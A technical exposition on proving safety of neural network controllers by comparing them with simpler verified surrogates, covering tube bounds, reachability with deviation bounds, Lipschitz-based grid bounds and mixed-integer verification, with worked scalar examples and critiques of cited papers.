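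A weaker property, *incremental stability*, also suffices. It allows two trajectories to separate at first, provided that their distance after k steps is at most C·ρ^k times the initial distance, with ρ < 1. To derive the tube, let the network control the plant up to some step and the surrogate from then on. Postponing the switch by one step displaces the next state by at most L_u·ε, and this displacement eventually shrinks under the surrogate's control. Summing the resulting displacements over all switching times bounds the tube's radius by C·L_u·ε/(1 − ρ). Ordinary stability, where every trajectory settles at the goal, does not by itself give such a constant, because it does not bound the distance between two trajectories on the way there.

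*Stability towards a goal* can still confine the system to a small region when the network controls it. In *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network imitates a predictive controller with an error of at most 0.00089. The proof uses the predictive controller's cost function, which measures how far the state is from the goal, to show that the loop converges to a small set around the goal. This set has 1.0 percent of the area of the invariant set. In 60 simulated runs of 120 steps, started close to the boundary of the invariant set, every trajectory entered the small set within 9 steps. Outside the small set, each step multiplied the excess cost by at most 0.932. The small set plays the same role as the radius L_u·ε/(1 − L), because inside it the approximation error can offset the controller's progress towards the goal.

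### Which loop must contract

In the derivation above, the surrogate's loop must contract, and the deviation bound must hold at the network's states. Exchanging the roles gives a second valid inequality:

|x_{k+1} − z_{k+1}| ≤ L_π·|x_k − z_k| + L_u·|π(z_k) − κ(z_k)|.

Here L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the network's closed loop. The deviation matters only at the surrogate's states, which are already known from the surrogate's reachable sets. However, the network's loop must now contract, and the network is the controller that was too complex to analyse.

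The inequality in this version gives no bound for the faulty network described earlier. That network's deviation is at most 0.24 on the surrogate's interval [−0.2, 0.2], but its output jumps at x = 0.19, so L_π does not exist.

The choice is reversed for a decision tree, because the tree's output jumps at its thresholds and the surrogate's loop therefore has no Lipschitz constant. If the network is continuous, only the version with L_π is available. Otherwise the verifier has to propagate reachable sets, which it can split to handle the jumps.

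Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, use the version based on the network. They compare the network's loop with a simple reference loop that has a trusted controller. They write the difference between the controllers' outputs as the network's slope times the distance between the trajectories, plus the deviation at the reference loop's states. An optimisation program then bounds the distance for all slopes and deviations within given ranges.

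Their first test is a simulated robot arm with one joint. Let ŷ be the reference angle over time, y the angle under the network, and ‖·‖ the square root of the time integral of the square. The program gives

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ·√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²), with γ = 0.05669.

Since ‖y‖ ≤ ‖y − ŷ‖ + ‖ŷ‖, this implies that ‖y − ŷ‖ is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) = 0.1202 times ‖ŷ‖. The ratio that γ bounds peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051 in two simulated runs, so the bound is fairly tight. For a simulated lander whose network has three hidden layers of 40 neurons, the corresponding limits are 10 to 20 percent of the reference for the three position coordinates and 1 to 2.5 percent for the velocities.

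These numbers cannot be used to shrink a safe region because they bound an integral over time. An error of 0.1 that lasts one second and an error of 1 that lasts a hundredth of a second have the same norm, 0.1, but the second could drive the arm into a wall. Zenati and colleagues also prove a theorem about the largest error at any moment, but the software they used computes only the integral bound. They read the range of the robot arm's deviation, ±0.2, off a plot, but a proof needs a verified bound.

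### Shrinking the safe region

If the tube's radius r_k bounds the distance between the surrogate's state z_k and the state x_k under the neural network at every step, then x_k is safe whenever z_k is more than r_k away from every unsafe state. The verifier therefore shrinks the safe set by the tube's radius and proves that the surrogate stays inside the smaller set. The surrogate's existing proof may already show this if it includes reachable sets.

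The simplest choice is a constant tube, which uses the largest radius at every step. In the scalar example with ε = 0.4, this radius is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the shrunken safe set is |z| ≤ 0.2. The surrogate keeps this interval invariant, since 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. Because the network and the surrogate start at the same state, the proof covers only initial states with |x₀| ≤ 0.2. The invariance theorem covers all of [−1, 1] for the same deviation bound.

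A time-varying tube recovers the missing states. At step 0 the two trajectories are at the same point, so there is no reason to subtract anything yet. The radius after k steps is 0.8(1 − 0.5^k), and it grows exactly as fast as the surrogate's reachable set shrinks:

| Step | Largest surrogate state from a start in [−1, 1] | Tube radius | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
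| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| limit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The sum never exceeds the limit of 1, so the proof covers every |x₀| ≤ 1.

A constant tube can achieve the same if the surrogate's trajectory can start from a different state than the network's. For a network that starts at x₀ = 1, the verifier can choose z₀ = 0.2. The distance starts at 0.8 and never exceeds it, because 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8. The designer can then use a single shrunken set for all times, but must find a suitable z₀ for every x₀.

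Without contraction, shrinking soon uses up the safe set. This happens with the vertical drone of Alsmeier and colleagues, whose Lipschitz constant in the state is 1.05. The permitted thrust error of 3 newtons contributes 0.15 per step and other disturbances contribute 0.001, so after 29 steps the radius is

0.151 · (1.05^29 − 1)/0.05 ≈ 9.41.

This margin removes about a third of the drone's altitude and velocity ranges. If the calculation continued to step 46, the radius would exceed 25, which is half the width of the velocity range, and no planned velocity would be left.

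Much of this loss comes from how the bound is calculated. In the drone's equations, an error of 3 newtons in the same direction for 29 steps changes the velocity by at most 29 · 0.15 = 4.35 metres per second and the altitude by about 3 metres. The Lipschitz radius is more than twice the velocity change and three times the altitude change, because it assumes every error could push the state in the direction that grows fastest.

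Alsmeier and colleagues mention a possible remedy, an additional feedback controller that pulls the real state back towards the planned one, but warn that adding it does not guarantee contraction. In the scalar example, a correction of −0.7 times the distance reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, but a correction of −0.1 reduces it only to 1.1, so the distance still grows. A correction of −2.5 gives a factor of −1.3, so the state overshoots the planned one by more at each step.

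Engineers can also build the contraction into the system. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) deals with motion planners that have millions of neurons, far too many for reachability analysis. The planner proposes a path, and a small verified controller keeps the vehicle close to it. The proof covers the planner and the tracking controller together, so the method requires changing the deployed system. If the network must run unchanged, the surrogate's feedback must already provide the contraction.

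### Adding the deviation at every reachability step

In the other approach, the verifier computes the surrogate's reachable sets instead of comparing trajectories. At every step it enlarges the set of possible outputs by ε, so the resulting sets contain all states that the network's loop can reach.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for a network that they replace by a smaller one. Their plant moves continuously, while the controller updates its output at fixed sampling times. For each sampling interval, the algorithm does the following:

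1. It computes the set of measurements that the controller could receive, given the current set of states.
2. It propagates these measurements through the small network to obtain a set of outputs.
3. It enlarges the output set by the deviation bound.
4. It computes all states that the plant can reach during the interval under any input in the enlarged set.

The states at the end of the interval are the starting set for the next one. The system is safe if none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state.

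Xiang and Shao compute the deviation bound, which they call the model reduction precision ρ, by combining the large and small networks into one. Both receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other, so the combined network's output is the deviation. If the small network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. An existing network verifier can then bound the size of this deviation.

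Their test case is a car with adaptive cruise control following another car that brakes. The original controller has 5 layers of 20 neurons and the reduced one has 2 layers of 5, with ρ = 1.0234. Both cars start at about 30 metres per second with at least 83 metres between them. The analysis covers 3 seconds, or 300 sampling intervals. Computing the reachable sets took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the reduced one.

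The eleven-fold speedup does not include the time needed to compute ρ. Xiang and Shao describe this as a one-time offline computation and report times only for the reachable sets. Computing ρ requires analysing the large network over the whole region of possible inputs, so the method saves time overall only if the same ρ is reused across many verification runs. The original network was also small enough to verify directly in 12 seconds, so the test shows that the proof can be faster but not whether the method works for networks too large to verify directly.

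In the preprint, the third step of the algorithm contains an error. It enlarges the reduced network's output set by a ball of radius ρ/2, but the radius must be ρ, because ρ is defined as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs. For example, if the original network always returns 1 and the reduced network always returns 0, then ρ = 1. Enlarging the output set {0} by 0.5 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which does not contain the original's output.

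The missing half probably matters little in the cruise-control test. According to the plant's equations, a constant error of 1.0234 in the commanded acceleration moves the car by about 3.3 metres in 3 seconds. It also changes the speed by about 2.6 metres per second, which raises the required distance by 3.6 metres. Half of the combined effect is about 3.5 metres, and the cars start at least 30 metres farther apart than required. This estimate ignores the controller's reaction to the displaced state, so a proof would still need a new run with the full ρ.

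The algorithm also never checks that the measurements stay in the set of controller inputs for which ρ is valid. If they leave that set, the deviation can exceed ρ and the computed sets may no longer contain the network's states. The verifier would avoid this error if it ran the check before the second step and stopped with no result when the check failed.

### Keeping the state and the input together

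The fourth step of Xiang and Shao's algorithm enters the set of states and the set of inputs into the plant's equation separately. This loses the connection between states and inputs, as the constant output bounds did earlier.

In the scalar example, if the current states are [−R, R], the calculation has to allow for x = R together with u = +0.7R, although the surrogate returns −0.7R there. The next radius is

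1.2R + 0.7R + ε + 0.1 = 1.9R + ε + 0.1,

and the factor 1.9 is back. With ε = 0.01 and a starting radius of 0.1, the radius is 0.30 after one step, 0.68 after two and 1.402 after three, so the computed set leaves the safe set at step 3. If the calculation keeps state and input together, the radius is 0.5R + 0.11 instead. It grows from 0.1 to 0.16, 0.19 and 0.205, and it never exceeds 0.22.

A better surrogate would not help, because even with ε = 0 the separate sets give 0.29, 0.651 and about 1.34, and the proof fails at the same step. The failure comes from how the verifier represents sets, and an engineer who doesn't realize this might spend weeks reducing the deviation.

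The remedy is to describe the output as a function of the state. A *Taylor model* does this with a polynomial p(x) and an interval I such that the output at x is always in p(x) + I. In the example, the network's output is in −0.7x + [−ε, ε]. Substituting this into the plant's equation gives 1.2x − 0.7x + [−ε, ε] + w, and the verifier can combine the first two terms into 0.5x before it computes any bounds. The deviation only widens the interval. Linear bounds on a network's output, which Harapanahalli and colleagues use, also preserve its dependence on the state.

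### Polynomial surrogates with local error bounds

Two methods from 2019, ReachNN and one by Dutta and colleagues, apply this idea to neural controllers. At each control step, both approximate the network by a polynomial on the current reachable set only, and bound the error on that set. ReachNN constructs Bernstein polynomials from the network's values on a grid and derives the error bound from the network's Lipschitz constant. Dutta and colleagues fit a polynomial to samples by regression and bound its error by solving an optimisation problem.

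The scalar example shows the advantage of a local bound. Suppose the network is π(x) = −0.7x + 0.1x³. Its deviation from −0.7x reaches 0.1 on [−1, 1], and with this single bound the reachable set shrinks only towards [−0.4, 0.4]. But on an interval [−R, R] the deviation is at most 0.1R³. If the verifier updates the bound at every step, the radius of the reachable set falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.48 and 0.35 and approaches 0.202, close to the limit of 0.2 for the surrogate alone. Fitting a new polynomial at each step can reduce the error further.

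But the verifier has to analyse the network again at every step and for every new starting set. The polynomials are temporary, and none is a controller that anyone could inspect or verify separately. With a distilled surrogate and one deviation bound, the verifier can reuse both for a different safe set or a longer horizon without analysing the network again, provided that the states remain in the region where the bound holds. A verifier can combine the two approaches by keeping one surrogate and storing a separate deviation bound for each part of the state space.

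Later tools build the polynomial from the network's internal structure. POLAR encloses each activation function between simple polynomial bounds and carries a Taylor model through the layers. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, used the December 2022 version and cited tests in which it was faster and more precise than other tools. Network size is still the main obstacle. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, the computed sets become very loose as networks grow, which limits this kind of reachability analysis to controllers with hundreds of neurons.

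### The two approaches compared

Geng and colleagues used the same controllers to test both ways of including the deviation. Their networks steer from camera images, which no reachability tool can handle, so they distilled small networks that read the true state. They computed reachable sets for these surrogates with POLAR. To enlarge the sets, they either expanded the boundary of every set by the distance between the surrogate's trajectories and the original network's, or added the difference between the two networks' outputs to the interval in the surrogate's Taylor model.

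Both bounds are statistical. For each small region of starting states, Geng and colleagues sampled 60 starts, recorded the largest difference in each run, and took the 58th smallest of the 60 values. With a probability of at least 95 percent, a further random start from the region has a difference no larger than this. They counted a region as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal set. The following table gives the percentage of truly safe regions that each method verified:

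| | Trajectory distance, one surrogate | Output difference, one surrogate | Trajectory distance, several surrogates | Output difference, several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 46.6 | 6.0 | 79.4 | 40.5 |
| Mountain car | 72.2 | 10.5 | 72.1 | 26.6 |
| Cart-pole | 72.3 | 65.5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |

Both methods took about six hours per benchmark, and trajectory distance did better in every case. A likely reason is that the measured distance already includes the feedback's corrections, while a bound on the outputs must allow for the most harmful difference at every step. According to Geng and colleagues, a single surrogate also fits the network too poorly in some places to give a tight bound on the outputs. Using several surrogates, each trained for its own part of the starting set, helped the output method most.

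Geng and colleagues measured the trajectory distance by running the network's own loop. A proof for all starting states would have to derive this distance from Lipschitz constants or contraction, so their results do not show that the recursion for r_k would do equally well. Their purely statistical baseline, which uses no surrogate, verified 65.6, 46.9 and 67.0 percent of the truly safe regions on the three benchmarks. The output method did worse than this baseline on the pendulum and the mountain car, even with several surrogates.

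Their output difference also differs from the deviation e(x), because it compares the outputs at the same time, when the network's loop and the surrogate's loop may be in different states. Bounding this difference is enough if the verifier passes states and inputs separately, but not if it keeps them together in a Taylor model. Suppose that in the scalar example the network always returns 0.01, and both loops start at zero without disturbance. The surrogate's state and output remain zero, so the output difference is always 0.01. A Taylor model widened by 0.01 gives a bound that stays within 0.02 of zero. Under the network, however, the plant multiplies the state by 1.2 at each step, and the state reaches 0.26 after ten steps.

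## Bounding the deviation with Lipschitz constants and a grid

The invariance theorem and the tube calculation both require a deviation bound that holds at every state of a region. A computer can compare the network with the surrogate at only finitely many states, and the deviation may be larger between them. For example, a coarse sample could easily miss the faulty network's sliver between x = 0.19 and x = 0.2. Lipschitz constants make it possible to bound the deviation at the unsampled states too, because they limit how much each controller's output can change between samples.

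### The grid bound

Choose sample states x₁, …, x_N such that every state in the region lies within a distance δ of at least one of them, and let ε_D be the largest deviation at the samples. Let L_π and L_κ be the Lipschitz constants of the network and the surrogate on the region. (They now describe the controllers alone, not the closed loops of the tube calculation.) For any state x, take the nearest sample x_i and split the deviation into three differences:

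e(x) = [π(x) − π(x_i)] + [π(x_i) − κ(x_i)] + [κ(x_i) − κ(x)].

The first has size at most L_π·δ, the middle one at most ε_D, and the last at most L_κ·δ. At every state of the region, therefore,

|e(x)| ≤ ε_D + (L_π + L_κ)·δ.

This bound stays within the deviation budget ε* if

δ ≤ (ε* − ε_D)/(L_π + L_κ).

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, prove this for a network that imitates a model predictive controller. They use it to plan the training data. The designer fixes the permitted error, and the formula gives how densely the training states must cover the region. In distillation for verification, both controllers already exist, so the verifier can compare them at any state, not only at training states.

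In the scalar example, let the network be π(x) = −0.7x + 0.05 sin(10x). It deviates from the surrogate −0.7x by at most 0.05, and the budget is 0.4, which leaves 0.35 for the gaps between samples. The network's slope is −0.7 + 0.5 cos(10x), so L_π = 1.2, and the surrogate's slope is −0.7, so L_κ = 0.7. The largest permitted δ is therefore 0.35/(L_π + L_κ) = 0.35/1.9 ≈ 0.184. Each sample covers an interval of length 2δ, so six samples cover [−1, 1].

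With samples at the midpoints of six equal intervals, δ is 1/6 and the largest sampled deviation is just under 0.05. The proven bound is 0.05 + 1.9/6 ≈ 0.37. This is about seven times the true maximum, but it is below 0.4, so the invariance theorem applies and the network is safe on all of [−1, 1].

The number of samples depends on the constants the verifier can prove. If a crude method bounded L_π by 120 instead of 1.2, the bound would still be valid, but the verifier would need 345 samples. Two samples would be enough if the verifier used the Lipschitz constant of the deviation itself, which is only 0.5. The sum L_π + L_κ is larger than necessary because it allows for the two outputs moving in opposite directions, when both slope downwards everywhere and their slopes never differ by more than 0.5.

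### Growth with dimension

A grid with six points along each axis has 6ⁿ points in n dimensions. The following table gives the counts for the example and for a plant with four state variables at the same spacing:

| Constant in the bound | Largest δ | Samples in one dimension | Samples in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (deviation itself) | 0.7 | 2 | 16 |
| 1.2 + 0.7 | 0.184 | 6 | 1,296 |
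| 120 + 0.7 | 0.0029 | 345 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

Multiplying the constant by any factor multiplies the number of samples by that factor raised to the power n. The crude estimate of L_π makes the sum about 60 times too large, which in four dimensions multiplies the number of samples by about 11 million. Even with good constants, the grid soon becomes too large as the dimension grows. With twelve state variables, a common number for a quadrotor, six points per axis already make 2.2 billion samples.

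For the four-dimensional counts, the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. In Euclidean distance, the corner of a four-dimensional grid cell is twice as far from the centre as a face is, so the same δ requires 11 points per axis instead of 6, or 14,641 in total. The Lipschitz constants must use the same distance as δ.

A uniform grid is also inefficient, because the worst part of the region determines the spacing everywhere. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses Lipschitz bounds to compute a network's reachable sets and refines them by *branch and bound*, which bounds a large piece first and splits it only if the result is too loose. A verifier could bound the deviation in the same way and stop splitting a cell once its bound is below the budget.

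Covering less of the state space also reduces the computation. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) covers only the current reachable set, as the previous section described. It offers a bound from the theory of Bernstein polynomials and a tighter one from adaptive sampling. At the time, the tool approximated networks about as well as its competitors or better, but took longer. For a single surrogate with one fixed deviation bound, the region to cover is the invariant set or the tube.

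### Surrogates that jump

The bound fails for a decision tree with a constant output at each leaf, because the jumps at its thresholds leave it without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a tree returns −0.2 just below a threshold and −0.5 just above it. Two states a distance h apart, one on each side of the threshold, give outputs that differ by 0.3, so the constant would have to be at least 0.3/h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero.

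The remedy is to apply the bound to each leaf separately, using only samples from that leaf. The tree is constant within a leaf, so L_κ is 0 there. For example, a tree could divide [−1, 1] into eight equal leaves, each returning −0.7 times its midpoint. Its budget is about 0.31, since at x = 1 it returns −0.6125 and the disturbance can take the plant to 0.6875. With one sample in the middle of each leaf, the deviation bound is 0.05 + 1.2 · 0.125 = 0.2, which is within the budget. A leaf without a sample would have no bound, however narrow it is.

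### Bounding the network's constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. Exact algorithms exist, but *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes them as taking exponential time.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' norms. A layer's weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its norm, and common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch it. The product is usually far too large because it covers the worst case, in which the difference reaching each layer points in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but the second layer cancels the first layer's scaling,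 so the true constant is at most 1.

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, analyses all layers together. Take two inputs to the network and write Δ for the resulting difference in any quantity. For a neuron with input v and output φ, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the property that the method needs: the slope of φ stays between two known limits. For ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, these are 0 and 1. Δφ therefore lies between 0 and Δv, which means that Δφ·(Δv − Δφ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for a weight λ_j ≥ 0 for each neuron and the smallest L such that

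L²·|Δx|² − |Δy|² ≥ 2·Σ_j λ_j·Δφ_j·(Δv_j − Δφ_j),

where x is the network's input, y its output, and the program treats the differences Δx and Δφ_j as free variables. The right-hand side is never negative for the actual network, so |Δy| ≤ L·|Δx|. The search for the weights is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

The inequality is only a sufficient condition, so the result is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and not, in general, the constant itself, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out. The original paper also offered a more general version with a full matrix in place of the individual weights, but others later found counterexamples to it, so a proof can't rely on it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the counterexamples by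 keeping the matrix diagonal, which corresponds to the inequality above.

The semidefinite program grows with the depth of the network. ECLipsE, a later method, solves a sequence of small problems, one per layer, and its fast variant replaces each with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compare these methods on randomly generated ReLU networks with five inputs:

| Method | 5 layers of 40 neurons: bound | Time | 25 layers of 60 neurons: bound | Time |
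|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 24.3 | – | 106,596 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.7 | 0.008 s | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.9 | 4.8 s | 34 | 44 s |
| LipSDP | 3.8 | 7.4 s | 7.9 | 417 s |

For a small controller there is little reason to use the product bound. LipSDP took seven seconds and reduced the bound by a factor of 6.4. With five state variables, this means about 11,000 times fewer samples if the network's constant dominates the sum. The choice is harder for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. This matches the table's result for the smaller network, but for the larger one ECLipsE's bound is more than four times as large as LipSDP's. The same paper describes a newer variant, EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem and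 keeps LipSDP's optimal bound.

These bounds hold for all inputs, but the grid bound only needs a constant that holds within distance δ of each sample. Xu and Sivaranjani compute local bounds by first bounding each neuron's input over a ball of states. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is positive throughout the ball, its slope there is exactly 1, rather than anywhere between 0 and 1. For a network with 5 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms is 67, while the local bound is 12.2 on a ball of radius 5, 1.6 at radius 1/5, and 0.235 at radius 1/625. The last value equals the network's slope at the centre of the ball, so no smaller bound is possible.

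Computing a separate local bound for every sample is slow, however. On the network with 5 layers of 40 neurons, the most accurate variant took seven seconds per ball, or more than a year for a grid of six million points. The closed-form variant took 0.04 seconds per ball, or about three days for the same grid, but its bounds are much looser. It therefore makes sense to start with a few large cells and compute a new constant only when a cell has to be split.

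The steps so far do not give the Lipschitz constant of the deviation itself, which was much smaller in the example. If the surrogate is linear, the verifier can subtract its slope from an interval that contains the network's slopes. Here, subtracting −0.7 from [−1.2, −0.2] gives [−0.5, 0.5] for the slopes of the deviation. Xu and Sivaranjani cite methods that compute such intervals. If the surrogate is another neural network, the verifier can merge the two into one network that outputs their difference, as Xiang and Shao did. But multiplying the norms of the merged layers does not tighten the bound. If the two networks are identical, the deviation is zero everywhere, yet the product for the merged network is still twice the product for either one.

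### A limit enforced in training

One can also limit the network's Lipschitz constant during training, as Alsmeier and colleagues do for the chemical reactor in their 2026 paper. After every training step, their program computes the product of the layer norms, including the constants of the activation functions. If the product exceeds the limit, the program multiplies each of the m weight matrices by the m-th root of the ratio of the limit to the product, which brings the product back to exactly the limit. The limit for the reactor's network was 3.5, and the trained network's product was 3.4999. Because training enforces the limit, a loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant does no harm as long as the constrained network can still imitate the controller well.

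Distillation for verification cannot use this technique, because the network is already fixed. Without a limit, Lipschitz constants can be large even for small networks. Alsmeier and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training to produce a network with only 20 hidden neurons that controls an inverted pendulum, and its Lipschitz constant is 384.

The other network has a constant of 208, because its training also rewards matching the slope of the predictive controller at each training state and penalises large weights. Its largest error on the training states is also smaller, at 1.8 newton-metres instead of 3.2. If the network's constant dominates the sum, the reduction from 384 to 208 alone would allow about 3.4 times fewer training states for the same bound in two dimensions, which is the sparsification that is the paper's goal.

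Neither pendulum network has a useful guarantee, though. The training set has 350 grid points for angles from −2π to 2π and angular velocities from −1 to 1, so on a rectangular grid some states are at least 0.18 from the nearest grid point. Multiplying this distance by the Lipschitz constant of 208 gives an error bound of more than 37 newton-metres, before adding the predictive controller's own constant and the training error. Gravity exerts at most 9.81 newton-metres on this pendulum. In simulation both networks swung the pendulum up, but they violated the state limits for 47 and 40 percent of the run.

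### The reactor

The 2025 theorem assumes that the predictive controller has a single Lipschitz constant for the whole region, which Alsmeier and colleagues say they cannot guarantee for nonlinear plants. Their 2026 paper weakens this assumption and carries the method through to a controller with a stated error bound. The reactor's state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The predictive controller has the surrogate's role, and Alsmeier and colleagues reserve 0.01 of its permitted input error of 0.05 for the error on the training states. With constants of 3.1531 for the predictive controller and 3.5 for the network, the grid bound requires

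δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060.

Covering the controller's invariant set at this density required 6,417,883 training states. The predictive controller averaged 20.7 milliseconds per state in the tests, so computing the correct output for all of these states would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. Adding a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply the number of states by more than a hundred. The drone has only two state variables, but its larger constants and wider range of states still led to 1.2 million training states.

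The trained network's error on the training states was at most 0.0014, within the reserved 0.01. With this value, the grid bound is 0.0414, of which the Lipschitz term contributes 0.04. The largest error on the test trajectories was 0.00086, so nearly all of the bound allows for changes between grid points that were not observed in the tests. If the difference between the two controllers could be proven to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, about 3,300 states would be enough to keep the Lipschitz term at 0.04. With a network constant of 384, as for the first pendulum network, about 7 × 10¹³ states would be needed.

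The bound of 0.05 is proven only if the values used to compute it are proven, and several are estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the predictive controller's constant, 3.1531, from finite differences at 10,000 states. The largest slope in a sample is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the theorem needs an upper bound. In the scalar example, the steepest slope at the six sample points is 0.93, although L_π is 1.2. The reactor's bound can tolerate some underestimation because the network fits the training states better than planned. With the measured training error, the bound stays below 0.05 as long as the predictive controller's true constant is at most about 4.58, 45 percent above the estimate.

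The invariant set is also estimated. The invariance proof concerns the exact set, but the training states have to cover the estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues tested 194,481 grid points, 0.02 apart in each concentration, and kept the 60,626 for which the optimisation succeeded. This grid is more than three times as coarse as the one for the training states. A trajectory that leaves the estimated set but stays in the exact one reaches states that the training data may not cover. All 16,000 states in the simulated runs were inside the estimated set. Coverage can also have gaps at the edge of the estimated set, because the program discards training points just outside it, and one of these may have been the only point within δ of a state just inside.

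The hardest condition to check concerns jumps in the controller's output. A nonlinear predictive controller can switch abruptly between plans, just as a driver may pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a slightly different one. The 2026 theorem therefore requires a training state that is within distance δ of the current state and in the same neighbourhood, meaning a region in which the controller's output changes smoothly. This is the same idea as the leaf-by-leaf rule for trees, but it is harder to check because nobody has a list of the predictive controller's regions like the list of thresholds in a tree. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid does not ensure the condition, since the regions can have any shape, and that the designer has to choose the grid's density by heuristics.

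They do assume that the states at which the controller behaves irregularly have zero volume, like a surface in space. Continuously distributed random disturbances then have zero probability of taking the plant exactly onto such a state, so the final guarantee holds with probability one rather than for every possible disturbance. But the states within 0.006 of a surface do have volume, and for some of them the nearest training state may be on the other side. The theorem simply assumes that each of these states also has a training state close enough on its own side.

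## Bounding the deviation by exact search, bound propagation and random sampling

The grid bound is computed by evaluating the two controllers only at sample states and using Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. A program with access to the network's weights can bound the deviation over the whole region without a grid. If that takes too long, an engineer can compare the controllers on random trajectories, but this gives only a statistical guarantee.

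### The difference function

A verifier finds the smallest valid deviation bound by treating the deviation e(x) = π(x) − κ(x) as a single function and maximising |e(x)| over the region. If the surrogate is also a neural network, the difference is one larger network, as in the method of Xiang and Shao. If the surrogate is linear, the subtraction only adds a linear term to the network's last layer.

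The verifier can stop with a proof once it has an upper bound on |e(x)| below the deviation budget ε*, even if it has not found the exact maximum. It can also stop once it finds a state where |e(x)| exceeds ε*, because the invariance theorem then does not apply to this surrogate and region. The network may still be safe in that case.

Deciding whether two ReLU networks differ by less than ε everywhere in a region can take very long in the worst case, whether the answer is yes or no. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as verifying a single network.

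### Mixed-integer search

A ReLU neuron with input v returns z = max(0, v). Suppose v always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe the neuron by a variable β that is either 0 or 1 and four linear inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ v − l(1 − β), z ≤ uβ.

If β = 1, the second and third inequalities force z = v. If β = 0, the first and fourth force z = 0. All other operations in the network are linear, so the whole network can be written as linear constraints with one binary variable per neuron. Maximising e(x) and maximising −e(x) under these constraints are two *mixed-integer linear programs*, which standard solvers can handle. For a controller with several outputs, solving two such programs per output gives upper and lower limits on each component of the deviation.

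The solvers use branch and bound. They first allow every β to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the true maximum. If this bound is too high, they pick a neuron and treat β = 0 and β = 1 as separate cases. They drop a case once its upper bound shows that it cannot contain the maximum.

In the scalar example, let the network have three neurons:

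π(x) = −0.9·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x) + 0.6·ReLU(x − 0.5).

On [−1, 1], the first linear program bounds the network's deviation from −0.7x by 0.5, which exceeds the budget of 0.4. The bound is loose because at x = 0 the program allows the second neuron to return 0.5 and the third to return 0.25, when both actually return 0. The solver then splits on the first neuron and recomputes l and u for each half of the interval. For x ≤ 0, all three neurons are determined and the deviation is zero. For x ≥ 0, only the third is undetermined, and the bound falls to 0.1. This is within the budget, so the safety proof transfers after a single split. The bound is also exact, since the network deviates by 0.1 at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.

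The solver can drop more cases early when the bounds l and u are tighter. Schwan and colleagues list interval arithmetic and linear programming among the ways to compute these bounds.

### A guarantee that transfers

Schwan and colleagues applied this method to a power converter, whose state is a current and a voltage and whose input is a duty cycle between 0 and 1. The verified controller is a robust predictive controller that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1. As in the reactor example of Alsmeier and colleagues, this controller takes the surrogate's place and the network imitates it. The predictive controller solves a quadratic program at each step, and the program's optimality conditions can also be written as linear constraints, with one binary variable per inequality. The network and the predictive controller therefore fit into the same mixed-integer program.

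Schwan and colleagues trained the network, which has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, on 5,000 samples. Its worst-case deviation over all states from which the predictive controller has a solution is 0.073, below the designed tolerance of 0.1. The guarantee therefore transfers to the network, which keeps the current and voltage within their limits and brings the converter to a small robust invariant set around the target. Unlike the reactor proof, this proof uses no estimated Lipschitz constants, and it is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

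Clipping the network's output to the permitted range of control inputs cannot increase the deviation, because the verified controller's output is already inside that range. Schwan and colleagues also show that clipping can be written with two ReLU neurons, so the solver can include it.

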